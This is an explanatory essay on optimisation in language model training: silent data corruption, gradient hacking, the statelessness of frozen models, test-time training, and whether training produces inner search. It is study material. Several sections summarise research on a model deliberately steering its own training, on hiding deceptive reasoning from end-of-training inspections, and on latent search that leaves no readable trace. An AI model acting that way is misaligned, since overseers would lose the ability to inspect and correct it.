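Hardware faults provide a less artificial test. A faulty chip can produce a wrong number without triggering an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Google's Gemini estimated that such events could affect their training every one to two weeks.

Xia and colleagues imitated these faults in two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. At one step in every hundred, they corrupted 100,000 of the numbers that the network computes on its way to a prediction, or of the slopes that the trainer computes afterwards, but left the stored weights alone. Many faults on the way to a prediction made the loss jump, but the effect faded as later, correct updates accumulated. Faults in the part that determines which earlier tokens the network draws on had little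 visible effect at the time but left the largest difference at the end. That difference could still be small in absolute terms, because Xia and colleagues measured it against the spread between fault-free runs, which for the larger model was less than 0.0005 at the final step. When they injected faults much more densely into models of around a billion weights, unprotected training diverged.

Studies of recurring faults have found similar effects. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service. The errors were mostly small, yet they could lead a model to different final weights, and some caused spikes in the loss. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that permanent faults often leave the loss looking normal while the model ends up with different weights and behaves differently in use.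 In extreme cases the run fails completely. A training run can therefore recover from only a limited range of faults, its basin, and even within that range it restores the loss more reliably than the model's weights and behaviour.

Engineers can also widen the range of disturbances from which training recovers. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, built a detector for harmful updates and had the software redo the latest training step whenever it found one. This largely repaired the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The detector plays the same role as the robot in Flint's example of a ball in a valley, as does an engineer who notices a spike and restarts from a saved copy.

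### Which part does the optimising?

In the one-weight run, the roles are easy to separate. The trainer adjusts the weight, and the data help to set the target. We can check this by changing each part in turn. If we change the weight, the system corrects it. If we change the data, the system moves the weight towards a new target just as well. Changing the trainer is more likely to break the system. With a step size of 12, the weight jumps back and forth across 1.099 and never settles. If we reverse the sign of the update, the weight moves towards plus or minus infinity and the loss grows without limit.

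The arithmetic already makes the division between model and trainer less clean. The trainer needs s(w) to find the slope, so it has to run the model to calculate how to change it. In a large network, the slope for each weight depends on many other weights, as the slope for a depends on b. The model therefore supplies part of the trainer's calculation at every step, and a badly chosen set of weights can leave the trainer with no usable slope. This doesn't yet give the weights any control over where training leads, because the data and the formula for the loss are fixed beforehand.

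The division is also harder for a real model because developers select its training text, whereas the share of As in the example is given. They may change the mixture partway through training when a test goes badly. If the system under study is the computer and its data, such a change comes from outside and resets the target. If the system includes the developers, the data become one more thing it adjusts, and the target is something closer to "a model the company is happy with".

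Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer converts a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall keeps switching it as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a model on reward as an agent, but generally not the frozen model it produces, because that model has no way to adapt. Like Flint's, their account locates the adapting in the process as a whole, and they add that simple agents often get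 much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### Could a model steer its own training?

If a model could deliberately influence its own updates, its weights would be part of the optimiser, not just the thing being optimised. Hubinger (2019) named this possibility in *Gradient hacking*. He imagines a learned optimiser that has a different objective from the one its developers want and understands that it is in training. It might check its own objective and fail badly if the objective had changed. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so the trainer would leave the objective alone and the check would never have to trigger a failure.

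Hubinger was especially worried about developers who inspect a model for signs of deception only once, at the end of training. A model that expected the inspection might steer its updates so that the bad behaviour became a fixed habit, with no deceptive reasoning left to find. He thought developers should instead inspect the model throughout training, which requires methods efficient enough to run many times.

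The check faces a serious mathematical difficulty, because the trainer computes the slope of the loss at the current weights without ever trying out a changed objective. Wherever a smooth curve has a nonzero slope, a tiny move one way raises the loss and a tiny move the other way lowers it. A check that raises the loss only for larger changes does not affect the slope. The trainer also adjusts the weights that make up the check.

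The one-weight model can show both effects. Add a penalty for leaving −1, with a strength that the trainer can adjust like any other weight:

$$L(w) + c^2 (w+1)^2$$

At w = −1 the penalty has no slope, so the trainer begins to move w upwards as before. Once w has moved, reducing c lowers the loss, so the trainer reduces c as well. Both slopes are zero only where c is 0 and w is 1.099, and with small enough steps the run ends there. The penalty can delay this outcome, and when it is strong, doubling c makes the delay roughly sixteen times as long. This penalty is a fixed formula with no understanding of its situation, so it provides little evidence about what a clever learned optimiser could manage, but it shows why training tends to weaken a defence made of trainable weights.

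People who tried to design a gradient hacker by hand ran into the same problem. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) sums up their long online discussion, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Gao, who also wrote that summary, later explained the difficulty in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*. When the data are fixed, the loss landscape is fixed too, and the weights only pick out a point on it, so the model can't reshape the landscape, though people speak as if it could. Some of the weights can be treated as shaping the landscape for the rest if they are held fixed, but the trainer will not hold them fixed.

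Gao concludes that a gradient hacker would need to do one of three things. It could sit at a low point of the loss that also suits its own objective. It could exploit a weakness that keeps the trainer from reaching a low point, such as rounding errors or a run that stops early. Or it could change the loss by influencing the data, which is possible when training on reward, because the model's own outputs become training data. Gao suspects that nothing too strange happens in ordinary text prediction, but says he has no rigorous argument for this.

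Ngo (2022), in a post also titled *Gradient hacking*, doubts that Hubinger's check works as described but defends a weaker possibility. On his definition, a model only has to influence the course of training for a while and know something about its possible courses that the trainer does not use. The effect might last until deployment even if it would eventually disappear. Ngo thinks the best opportunities are at points where the landscape is nearly balanced between two directions, since a small push there could decide which way the run goes. The experiments by Kwok and colleagues partly support this, since tiny changes did redirect training. But these changes mattered most near the start, when a network has learned almost nothing and could hardly plan anything.

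Ngo also doubts that gradient hacking is a very useful category, since a model that reasons about its goals in general terms will affect its training whether or not it intends to. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) argues that an Anthropic model strengthened its own good intentions during reward training by writing about them earnestly. The original idea of gradient hacking requires deliberate steering, and the paper's answer to whether this happened in ordinary training is "generally, probably not". The distinction between what optimises and what is optimised therefore holds up well for a base model trained on fixed text, but less well once the model's own writing feeds back into its updates.

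### What follows for the finished model

A finished model can be part of an optimising system without being an optimiser itself. In Flint's example, builders replace a wall that somebody knocks down, but the finished house cannot rebuild its own walls. The one-weight model is an extreme case. Its training run searches for a good weight and recovers from interference, but the trained model consists only of the number 1.099, and a note reading "A, 75%" would give the same prediction.

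A model counts as finished only if nothing is still updating its weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a model on its own attempts while it works on a single problem. During that time, the training system is still running and may correct a disturbance to the weights. Most deployed models have no trainer attached and resemble the right-hand side of the table.

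A finished model may still be an optimiser. The training system reaches low loss, but models with very different contents can have the same low loss. Gao gives a deliberately absurd example of two networks that read handwritten digits. The first reads every digit correctly and does nothing else. The second does the same, but also checks whether its input contains the factors of a huge number that nobody has factorised, and if so prints a plan for turning the universe into paperclips. Both have the same loss because no training image contains those factors.

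Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about the risks of AI, that he wants a definition based on internal structure because he wants to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimiser. Gradient descent selects among internal mechanisms and is biased towards some of them, so the question is hard to answer without knowing what an optimiser looks like on the inside.

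## What does a trained model do outside its training loop, and is it stateless?

A trained model normally runs without the training loop, so nothing computes a loss or changes the weights. There is also no correct next token to check its predictions against, because nobody has yet written the rest of the email or poem it is continuing. The model is then a fixed function from contexts to next-token probabilities.

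Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, recommends thinking of a trained model as a stateless function. A function is stateless if it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its output depends only on its current input. In a chat, that input is the whole conversation so far, including the new message. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who says the company loads the same file of weights onto tens of thousands of identical servers and the file never changes. So it should make no difference which server answers the next message, as long as it receives the whole conversation. A new chat starts without any of the old text. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot, and he considers the effort wasted.

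Some people conclude that a finished model cannot be an optimiser. One version compares the model to a dead person's will, which can provide for many contingencies but cannot form a new plan when something unexpected happens. To judge this argument, we need to know what is stateless, because using a model rarely involves only one function call.

### The same text gives the same probabilities

Users often get different answers to the same question because the software chooses tokens at random, not because the model has memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward pass itself is deterministic. The output is also deterministic if the software always takes the most probable token or reuses the same random seed.

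A service may get slightly different probabilities for the same text if it adds the same numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. These differences carry no information from earlier conversations.

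The key-value cache looks more like a memory. In a transformer, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the network processes a later token, it uses a process called attention, which compares that token's "query" with the earlier keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier value. The software stores the keys and values in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, the cache grows by about 136 kilobytes per token.

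*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cache adds no information. The network gets each key and value by applying frozen weights to numbers it has already computed for that token, and it could recompute those numbers from the text. The researchers had six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights, write 30 tokens with the cache and without it, always taking the most probable token. The two texts were identical every time. The experiment is small, but the result follows from how a transformer works. To rebuild the keys for layers that look back only over a limited window, the software also needs each token's position in the window, which it can find by counting.

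Discarding part of the cache without rebuilding it changes the output, because the network is in effect working from a different context. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that save space this way, and only 5 to 28% of the resulting tokens matched the original text.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cache as a hidden state that grows with every token. The two descriptions are compatible. The cache changes as the text gets longer, so it is a state, but anyone with the text and the weights can rebuild it.

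### Where the state comes back

Once the software has picked a token at random, nobody can recover that token from the prompt and the weights alone. The token joins the context and affects every later prediction for as long as it stays there. So a model does have a state while it is writing, which is the text so far.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here the states are all the contexts the model can receive. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, and a context holds one to three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01, the chain can move to 010 or 011. The context 110 has no room for a fourth token, so the software drops the first token and the chain moves to 100 or 101.

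Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 such digits, in which each digit depended on the sum of the three before it. They then recorded the network's probabilities for every possible context, which gave them a complete table of the chain. The six shorter contexts occur only at the start, because the text never gets shorter. After that, the chain moves among the eight full ones. They prove that the probability of being in each context eventually settles to a fixed value, whatever the prompt was. The time this takes depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of 2, the toy model's probabilities settled in about 30 steps. At 1 they took about 300, and at 0.2 they had not settled after a million.

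To see why low temperatures matter, we can suppose that a network has learned such a rule perfectly, writing 0 after an even sum and 1 after an odd one. If the software always takes the most probable token, 000 and 111 repeat forever, while 010 and 101 alternate. The other four contexts form a ring, from 001 to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. The prompt determines which pattern the text follows, and without randomness the text never leaves it.

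This small chain also shows how Flint's definition applies to a model that is writing. Suppose the text has settled on 000 and somebody changes the last digit to 1. The text now goes round the ring and never returns to 000, so it has not corrected the disturbance. Now suppose a different model gives 0 a probability of 99% whatever the context. From any of the 14 contexts, writing three more tokens leads to 000 about 97% of the time, and the text returns to 000 just as reliably if somebody overwrites the digits. By Flint's definition, this model and its writing software form an optimising system with 000 as its target, even though the weights are frozen and the function keeps nothing between calls. The example is as trivial as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, but it shows that a stateless part can belong to a system that recovers from disturbances.

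For a full-sized model, the Markov account is less informative. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the table for GPT-3 would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, while the training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. They prove that after n tokens, the remaining effect of the prompt on any entry is at most

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

where K is the greatest length of a context and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. GPT-3 has more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ full contexts, so ε must be below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰. The guarantee would then have no practical force until the model had written something like 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens, far more than in any conversation.

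We also can't tell from the label "Markov chain" how the model arrives at its probabilities. A chess program that plays against itself and considers only the current position is a Markov chain too, no matter how deeply it searches before each move.

### How much fits into one forward pass

A single call has limits, mainly because of the network's depth. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the layer below has finished. The number of layers, 34 in the Gemma model, therefore limits how many steps the network can take in one pass when each step needs the result of the one before.

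Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ in one pass, even if the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the input. Li and colleagues show that if the precision is also fixed, no single transformer can tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even for strings of every length.

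*Let Me Think!* (2025) presents the TC⁰ limit as evidence that such a transformer cannot directly determine whether a path connects two points in a network. The limit does not prove this, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller.

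A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a model can solve grows with the number of steps.

| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
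| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve while reading the input once, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues prove a similar result by having a transformer simulate a circuit one gate at a time. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's inputs, the network computes its output, and the software adds that output to the context as a token. The next pass can use the result from its first layer, so it has the model's full depth available for further computation. A model with 34 layers that writes a thousand tokens can therefore run 34,000 layers in sequence, although each call passes only one new token to the next.

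They also tested this on trained networks. In one task, each item in the input rearranged five objects, and the network had to work out the result of applying all the rearrangements in order. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Networks that wrote out the result after each rearrangement could solve the task. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate results, but those results did not go back into the context, and these networks did not solve the task well either. The improvement therefore came from using the written results, not just from having more to learn from.

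The theorems concern what some choice of weights could compute on inputs of any length. They don't show that training will find those weights. On a short input, 34 layers may be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly modified transformer for their positive results, and they note that running a large model for the number of steps needed to solve every problem in P is probably impractical.

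These limits still allow some kinds of search in a single call. Finding the largest of n scores takes no more depth as n grows, because a circuit can compare every pair at once and pick the score that no other exceeds. A network could therefore compare many candidates in parallel in one forward pass. But a long search in which each step depends on the last would not generally fit, so the model would have to write its steps down or use a different design. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews "looped" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly without producing text and can also carry out step-by-step algorithms. A search inside such a network would leave no written steps to read.

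### Memory between conversations

Some products carry information from one conversation to the next. Willison describes the memory feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024. During a conversation, the chatbot can have the software record a short note, such as the user's name, and the software then adds that note to the context of later conversations. Users don't see the note in the context, but they can read and edit the list of notes. The state is stored in the notes, and the weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes similar agents, which have frozen weights and keep what they learn from feedback in a separate store.

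Removing a piece of information from a model's context shows whether the model also holds it in its weights. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a model may work out from a user's criticism how to improve its answer, but it loses the improvement once the criticism is no longer in its context. The paper proposes turning such feedback into lasting changes to the weights. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers train a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then ask about each fact without stating it, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. For comparison, they put the fact in the original model's prompt.

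A company may also train its next model on users' conversations. Willison doubts that companies feed in everything people type, but says that nobody outside them can be sure. If a company did train on a conversation, the effect would appear only months later, in a new file of weights produced by a new training run.

### Models that keep training while in use

In some recent designs, part of the network changes as it reads, so "outside the training loop" no longer describes the model. Sun and colleagues built layers whose hidden state is itself a small model with weights W. For each token x, the layer takes a step of gradient descent,

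$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

and then uses the updated weights to compute its output. In the simplest version, the loss ℓ measures how well the small model reconstructs the token's numbers from a corrupted copy. This is the trainer's rule from ordinary training, but here it runs inside the forward pass. An ordinary training run, the "outer loop", sets the rest of the network's weights beforehand, including the ones that define what the small model has to reconstruct.

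*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on the next-token loss as it reads. The model reads about a thousand tokens, measures how well it predicted them, and adjusts some of its weights before reading on. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a frozen layer beside it to preserve earlier knowledge. The model also updates these weights whenever its own output has filled a batch, so it trains on text it has just written. With 3 billion weights, it used longer contexts as well as a full-attention transformer did, and it was 2.7 times faster on a context of 128,000 tokens.

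How much a network gains from gradient steps taken while in use depends heavily on its starting weights. Tandon and colleagues tested a toy network without attention, which could see only the latest token and had to rely on its gradient steps for everything earlier. When the outer loop had trained the starting weights in the usual way, the steps helped only slightly. They then trained the starting weights to give a low loss after the steps, in effect selecting the network for how well it learns while in use, and it did almost as well as one with full attention.

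*Titans* (2025) describes a memory module that stores data in its own weights during use and prioritises surprising inputs. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original results were hard to reproduce because the first paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

In many of these designs, the changes are temporary. The software in *ParaTTT* (2026) resets them to zero at the start of every sequence. *GradLev* (2026) distinguishes "fast" weights, which change with each observed token, from "slow" weights, which stay fixed once the model is in use. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training" because typically nothing the model has learned carries over once the memory is cleared.

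If the software resets the weights for each text, the changed weights, like the key-value cache, depend only on the text and the starting weights, so anyone with both could rebuild them. The model as a whole is still a fixed function from text to probabilities, even though it runs gradient descent on every text it reads.

It is less clear that the purpose of such a network is to minimise the loss in the formula. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports that when networks of this type took extra gradient steps during use, the inner loss usually fell, but the networks got steadily worse at their actual task. A designer can therefore build an explicit objective into a network whose usefulness doesn't come from pursuing that objective as far as possible. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the reconstruction target with the numbers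 that the network computes at the next position, which ties the inner loss more closely to prediction.

If a model's weights kept their changes from one user to the next, the model would carry state between conversations, and its answer to a question could depend on what a stranger had asked the week before. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that test reports and safety reviews refer to the exact numbers in a released file, so they no longer apply once those numbers change. The paper proposes a way for a released model to keep learning without altering the file.

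### Does "stateless" mean "not an optimiser"?

Whether a system is stateless does not settle whether it is an optimiser, because it can have either property without the other. A linear-programming solver may keep nothing from one problem to the next. If someone enters the same factory's figures twice, it runs a full search each time and finds the same best mix of products. The definition of search from Hubinger and colleagues does not require a system to remember earlier searches. Some language models are also built to run an optimisation algorithm, gradient descent, on each text and then reset, so they keep nothing between texts. A diary has plenty of state, and its contents may affect what its owner does next week, but it compares no options and corrects nothing.

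The argument also fails for optimisers that steer their surroundings. A thermostat can follow the rule "heat on below 20 degrees" with no record of earlier temperatures. If somebody opens a window and the room cools below 20 degrees, the same rule turns on the heating. The room holds the state, and the thermostat only has to respond to it. In a conversation, the text can hold the state for the model.

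For the same reason, the comparison with a will is misleading. A will is written once, but software calls the model again after every token, and each new message adds information about what has happened since. A chess program with fixed code can find good moves in positions that its programmers never saw. We can't tell whether a language model can do something similar just from knowing that its function is fixed, because that depends on what the function computes.

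A single call to a stateless model can't correct for anything that happens after it returns its probabilities. If somebody then changes the text, only another call can respond, and that call has no record of the earlier version. Suppose a model has written that a train leaves at 9:40, and a user changes this to 8:40. The next call treats 8:40 like the rest of the text. If the timetable is still in the context, the model may well correct the mistake, but it will be relying on the timetable and not on any memory of having written 9:40.

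It also follows that a frozen model can't carry a plan from one call to the next unless it can work the plan out again from the context. The context need not state the plan in words. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that in models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The network therefore computes the same numbers for the tenth token in every later pass, as long as the first ten tokens stay in place. If those numbers amount to a decision, all later tokens can use it, even though a reader might see no sign of it in the text.

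A model cannot carry a plan it formed in one conversation into another that has no text or notes in common with the first. The two conversations may still develop in similar ways, because the model uses the same weights in both and gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text.

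## Why might next-token training produce a model that searches inside?

A frozen network that keeps nothing between calls could still run a search within each call. Whether real language models do this depends on training, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. A search procedure should therefore appear only if it helps predict text and a series of these steps can lead to it.

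### Varied problems and short descriptions

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) discusses which tasks and training methods are likely to produce a learned optimiser. Its argument is theoretical, partly because the tools for inspecting networks were too limited to show whether a given one was an optimiser. Its premise is that doing well at a task takes a certain amount of optimisation, which either the trainer or the trained model can supply. Tic-tac-toe needs none at run time, since a few simple rules give perfect play and the trainer can build them in. But if most problems are new, the trainer can't prepare for each one, while a model that searches can work out an answer at run time.

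They express this in a toy calculation. Each bit of optimisation power halves the set of remaining candidates, much as in Yudkowsky's measure. The trainer has P bits to spend on a model that will face N kinds of problem, each needing a completely different policy. Building a model that can do x bits of search on any problem costs the trainer f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over all N kinds, so the total for each problem is

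$$x + \frac{P - f(x)}{N}$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x that makes this total highest. For illustration, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Kinds of problem | Best amount of search | Total bits per problem | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 bits | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of problem, but with a thousand, the trainer does best to put everything into it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model's finite computing power limits x. A limit of 5 bits, enough to pick the best of 32 candidates, would reduce the total for a thousand kinds of problem from 100 to about 15, which is still more than the 10 achieved without search.

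Language only partly fits these assumptions. English grammar is much the same in an email and a poem, so whatever the trainer builds in for one also helps with the other. N should therefore be far smaller than the number of different texts, though nobody knows how small. Hubinger and colleagues admit it is unclear how to divide an environment into separate problems.

The other main argument is that a search routine can be a short description of a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up much more space than a general method for finding a path. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a program that solves every maze even though the training data contained only one.

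"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that search is more likely when a task involves predicting people. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Predicting what someone will decide may require a process similar to that person's own judgement, and a system that can reason about how people optimise might be able to use the same machinery to do its own optimising.

Some of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues describe make search in a language model less likely. If developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, it is generally better to do the optimising during training. A penalty on running time also favours this, and they conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimiser. They also question whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm. A partly built one may be useless, in which case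 the loss would not fall until most of the algorithm was in place. This obstacle is smaller for methods that improve an answer step by step, because a single step in one layer can lower the loss.

### Looking ahead to guess one word

Later in 2020, a contributor to the Alignment Forum made an argument specifically about GPT. The argument starts from beam search, a procedure that some text-generating software runs outside the model. The software keeps a few promising continuations, extends each by one word, discards all but the best few and repeats. It can therefore avoid a word that looks good at first but leaves no good way to continue.

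The contributor's example is a poem about cheeses in which "orange" seems the likeliest next word. Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so the poet is more likely to have written "marigold". A model that looked ahead could account for this before predicting the word. Suppose it first assigns 60% to "orange" and 40% to "marigold", then searches possible continuations and finds a good rhyme in 5% of those after "orange" and 50% of those after "marigold". Multiplying gives 0.03 and 0.20, which scale to 13% and 87%. If the poet did write "marigold", the surprise drops from 0.92 to 0.14. Training would then strengthen whatever produced the better prediction.

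Commenters objected that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from looking ahead, because its probability for "orange" would already equal the total probability of all continuations that begin with "orange", including those that fail to rhyme. The contributor agreed, but was talking about imperfect models during training. Looking ahead might be one way such a model gets closer to the right probabilities.

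A more damaging objection was that text is hard to predict more than a few words ahead. People keep writing because their readers couldn't have guessed the rest, so a model's predicted continuation soon differs from the real one. The commenter compared this to weather forecasting and doubted that even a perfect beam search would help a language model much. "Orange" might also be the right word, if the writer wanted to show how hard it is to rhyme.

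The contributor replied that looking ahead needn't be accurate, as long as it improves the guess. Another commenter pointed out that the choice between "a" and "an" always depends on the next word. A little look-ahead is therefore useful in almost any English text, but this example doesn't show that looking ten words ahead would help. A model that had learned to look two words ahead might extend the method to look further, but the sceptical commenter thought this would be a small step only for a network that can run the same layers repeatedly, which a transformer can't.

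A model could also get the poem right without looking ahead, by learning that poets rarely end a line with "orange". The contributor conceded that this might usually be easier. On this poem, both methods could give 13% and 87%, so the probabilities would not show which method the model had used.

The contributor cared about the difference between a rule about rhymes and a general look-ahead routine because the rule is of little use elsewhere, while the routine might appear in tasks where nobody expected it. Training text contains chess problems such as "black to move and win in six", and a routine that helped with poems might also help solve them. One general routine may also use fewer weights than many special rules.

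One commenter thought GPT probably considers several ways a text could go, such as a happy or a sad ending, judges which are likely and picks a word accordingly. When asked whether that would make GPT a learned optimiser, the commenter replied that the question probably doesn't have a yes-or-no answer, and that what matters is whether the same machinery would work in other domains.

### What a search costs

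A language model has to compute its next-token probabilities each time it runs, because the full table that Zekri and colleagues describe would be far too large to store. This rules out the literal version of a simpler view, that the model only samples from a distribution prepared in training and any searching happened then. A commenter who described GPT-4 this way allowed that the computation might include a hidden search. The discussion of *searching for searching for search* (2024) includes a more careful claim, that producing one distribution over next tokens doesn't require search. That seems right, but training may still produce a model that searches.

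*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives a reason to think that training usually won't produce a model that searches inside. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarcer than computer time. The shortest program for a task is often a search, and often a very inefficient one. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, which might have 50 steps in sequence and a hundred million multiplications in each. Any multiplication the network uses on a candidate it rejects is one it can't use to compute a better answer directly.

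The maze argument depends on a strong preference for short descriptions, which weakens it for language models. Developers give these models billions of weights, and gradient descent doesn't penalise them for each one they use. The post therefore predicts something more like a large collection of heuristics, and cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a system that plays extremely well and very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before each action.

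AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is a harder case. It considers tens of thousands of positions before each move, but it also contains a network that learned to imitate the results of such searches. The author suspected that this network doesn't search when it runs alone, but admitted some confusion about this. If that is right, a network can also learn to predict people who plan without itself planning.

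One commenter defended the preference for simplicity by arguing that more settings of the weights produce simple behaviours than complicated ones, so training that starts from random weights is more likely to find a simple behaviour. The author answered that a large grid of random numbers generally has no description shorter than the grid itself, so the pressure towards simplicity may be tiny. Neither settled how strong this pressure is in a real language model, and even a strong one would not necessarily produce a model that searches.

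The post allows for exceptions, such as a maze that changes at random every time. Such a maze may have no shortcuts, and search then takes few resources compared with the alternatives. The argument also covers only selection in Demski's sense, so gradient descent might still produce controllers.

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defended inner search on two further grounds. Some heuristics help with a very wide range of problems, and search is recursive, since solving a large problem means solving smaller ones inside it. A network that needed to solve many subproblems could therefore use a general routine for all of them.

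The two writers also meant different things by "search". For johnswentworth, it is any method that finds good solutions to a broad class of problems, however few candidates it tries. People mostly solve hard problems this way, by thinking about subproblems and analogies. For the other author, evaluating a few dozen possibilities hardly counts as search, and calculating the answer directly doesn't count at all. A network could therefore satisfy johnswentworth's definition while confirming the other post's prediction, in which case much of the dispute would disappear.

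### How much of a search fits into the layers

A plan with four steps and 30 options at each step has 30⁴, or 810,000, possible versions, and picking the best one takes about 19.6 bits of optimisation. A transformer can compare many candidates at once, but if it generates and scores them all within a single token's position, it needs a separate copy of the weights that do the scoring for each candidate. Candidates already written out in the text don't need separate copies, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

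*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains that a transformer's layers also restrict search. Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards and a layer can't call itself. If a search needs to score positions at three successive stages, the network must learn the scoring routine three times, in three sets of weights, whereas a programmer could write it once and call it three times. The same algorithm therefore has a much longer description in a transformer, which removes part of its advantage over heuristics.

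These limits rule out a complete search of a large tree in one pass, but there are cheaper ways to search.

| Method | Candidates to score |
|---|---|
| Score every complete plan | 810,000 |
| Find the best route to a known halfway point, and the best route on from it | 1,800 |
| Group the 30 options into five kinds and plan with those | 625 |
| Keep only the best two partial plans after each step | 210 |

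All of these shortcuts can miss the best plan. Keeping two partial plans still takes four rounds, one after another. With a known halfway point, the network needs fewer rounds as well as fewer candidates, because it can work on both halves at the same time.

NicholasKees and janus think a learned search may well use shortcuts of this kind. Chess masters remember boards as groups of pieces rather than single pieces, and their memory advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A player can also look for threats first and ignore every plan that doesn't address them. Someone planning a long trip will probably need a flight and a way to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. If a network searches this way, its candidates might be threats or stages of a journey, and a researcher looking only for a list of finished plans would miss them.

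They also mention evidence that transformers often have a tentative answer in their early layers and refine it in later ones. A network might use a draft answer to notice a constraint, then use the constraint to improve the draft. This would be a search with very few candidates. A commenter asked the selection argument's author whether a network could combine heuristics with some search. The author replied that five steps of improvement from a good starting point would not be very search-like, because whatever chose the starting point would already have done most of the optimising.

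The model can also spread a search over many tokens, reusing the same weights in every pass. It can list several options, compare them and choose one, all in words a reader can follow. After the arrival of models that write long chains of reasoning, one commenter found it ironic that people had expected search to lose out because it is computationally inefficient. But this search takes place in the text over many passes, while the 2022 post was about what happens inside a single pass. A base model might also list options simply because people do so in the text it learned from.

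### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Much of the confidence that training can produce optimisers comes from the example of evolution. Hubinger and colleagues use it partly as an existence proof, since evolution selects only for reproduction but produced humans, who can plan. They add in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. The example shows that selection can produce an optimiser, but concluding that gradient descent probably will requires showing that the two processes are alike in the relevant ways.

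Evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, so there is pressure to describe the brain compactly. Gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues point out this difference, and the 2022 post uses it to explain why evolution might favour search when gradient descent does not. So both sides accept that one pressure towards search in evolution, the need for a compact description, is weaker or absent in language model training.

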